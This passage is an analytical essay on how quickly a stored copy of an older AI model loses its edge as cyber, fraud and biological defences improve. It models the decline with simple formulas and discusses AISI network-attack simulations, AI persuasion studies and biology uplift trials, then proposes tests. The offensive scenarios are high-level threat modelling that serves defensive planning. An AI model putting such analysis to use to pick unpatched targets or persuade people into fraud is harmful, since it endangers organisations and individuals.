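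When frontier models improve faster, the same improvement to an old model also offsets fewer months of their progress. If a new harness doubles the length of task an old model can complete, it offsets eight months of progress at the November rate but only 4.7 at the February rate. The February figure does not depend much on any one model, since leaving one out moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It depends more on the tasks. Only six would take a human expert eight hours or longer, and the newest models succeed at nearly all of those, so the test can no longer measure how far ahead they are.

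The trend gives a value for *g* but not for *L*. An updated version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten, but those networks were undefended. AISI cautions that such results do not show how well these abilities would work against defended real-world systems. A model that succeeds in these simulations may still fail against the bank.

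The best evidence for *L* is the slow disappearance of Conficker, which suggests that lags of several years are realistic for neglected machines. *L* can range from days for a browser that updates itself to decades for a hospital computer that still runs Windows XP. The difference between those extremes affects the fading time more than any plausible change in the frontier's pace would.

### Fraud and persuasion

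The formula assumes that a target's defences keep up with frontier AI, but people's defences may not keep up at all. Nothing protects people from a convincing lie in the way that a software update can fix the same flaw on a million computers.

Some current models already seem to be more persuasive than human experts, so a model stored today could still be unusually persuasive when somebody restarts it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The result does not show that AI would be equally good at fraud, because people have less reason to be suspicious when asked for a donation than when asked for a bank password.

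Suppose the copy starts *a* points above the level that people can resist, including any revival gain, and that their resistance rises by *r* points a year. The copy loses its advantage after:

*T* = *a* / *r*

If *a* is 7.5 and people's resistance rises by 1.5 points a year, a tenth as fast as the frontier, this takes five years. If people don't become more resistant, it never happens. Both numbers are invented, and Epoch AI's index would be a poor scale for them because it measures general ability, not persuasion.

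People may become somewhat harder to scam over time. They learn to recognise a scam after enough of their friends have fallen for it, and families can agree on a code word for emergencies. But a model can write a different message for every victim, which makes warnings about particular wordings less useful. People also forget old warnings, and every year some become adults or start using online banking with little experience of fraud.

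The faster improvements will probably come from systems that protect the victim. An email provider can use a frontier model to block suspicious messages, and a bank can delay an unusual payment or phone the customer. These defences can improve as frontier models do, after a lag, as in the original formula. They do little to protect someone whom a chatbot persuades over several weeks to make payments that look ordinary.

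Newer models reduce the threat an old copy adds, even if the copy would be as effective against its victims in 2036 as it is now.

### Biology

A stored model's knowledge of biology stays useful longer than its knowledge of software flaws, because flaws can be patched, while a correct laboratory procedure will usually still work ten years later. Countermeasures can improve, such as through stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders or faster vaccine production, but they depend on laws, factories and public health agencies as well as on AI.

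It is less clear how dangerous existing models are. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026) found that models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help with laboratory work. If that result is right, old copies of those models pose little biological threat to begin with, at least in the hands of novices. But the trial may have missed a moderate effect, and it does not show how much those models would help a trained biologist or how much later models would help anyone.

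AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research on more than 30 frontier systems, seems to conflict with the laboratory result. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The two findings are compatible, since a novice can write a good plan and still fail to carry it out. The laboratory result deserves more weight in assessing the threat from stored copies, because a plan harms nobody until someone carries it out.

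A copy that is now too weak to help a novice could become more of a threat in storage. Suppose the revived copy is *k* points below the level a novice would need, and that level stays the same. If the revival gain grows by *h* points a year, the copy reaches that level after *k*/*h* years. If *k* is 10 and *h* is 5, that takes two years. Retraining on newer material or instructions from a stronger model could produce such growth, though mainly in the copy's absolute threat.

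### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives one date per target, but most attackers can choose among many. A criminal who wants money doesn't care whether the victim is the bank or the clinic. Suppose half of all organisations have a lag of six months, 30% have a lag of two years, 15% have a lag of five years and 5% never update. With *g* = 15 and a fixed gain of 7.5 points, the copy can still attack the following shares:

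| Time since storage | Organisations still open to the copy |
|---|---|
| Before 1 year | 100% |
| 1 to 2.5 years | 50% |
| 2.5 to 5.5 years | 20% |
| After 5.5 years | 5% |

After six years, the average organisation is safe, but in a group of 10,000, the attacker would still have 500 to choose from. As in the earlier example with fast and slow patching, the rest of the decline takes longer than one would expect from its quick start.

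The clinic's constant five-year lag is also optimistic because it assumes that the clinic eventually installs every improvement. If nobody updates a machine, its lag grows by a year every year and the copy never falls behind the machine's defences. If automated repair shortened the clinic's lag by six months every year, the clinic would be safe after about 3.7 years instead of 5.5. No published trend shows whether lags across the economy are getting longer or shorter. The backlog of open-source repairs suggests that finding flaws faster does not by itself shorten lags.

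A single score also can't show uneven abilities. An old copy may still find some flaws that newer models miss, or it may have a high general score but lack one skill that an attack requires.

Finally, a copy that has fallen behind can still succeed, though it is less likely to. Suppose a copy attacks 1,000 organisations a year, and each attack has a 1% chance of success in the year when their defences catch up with it. If that chance halves every year afterwards, the attacker can expect ten successes in the first year, five in the next and about 20 in total, all after the date on which the formula counts these organisations as safe. That may be tolerable for ordinary theft, but even one success would be too many for an attack that could cause a catastrophe.

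Researchers could test the formula directly by rerunning an unchanged model every year against current versions of the same systems. Browsers would be a good start, because their makers release new versions often and old versions remain available for comparison. Testers could give Claude Opus 4.6 the same budget and harness for each new version of Firefox and record how many working attacks it finds. A second series with the best current harness would measure the revival gain. Testing software that clinics use would be harder to arrange, but it would reveal more about the long lags that mostly determine the fading time.

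Some experiments already include parts of this test. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues ran the same GPT-4o agent with and without decoys, which shows how one added defence affects an unchanged model, but they did not compare defences from different years. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks. If it keeps the older models and reruns them as those defences improve, it could measure how quickly a model becomes less effective against them.
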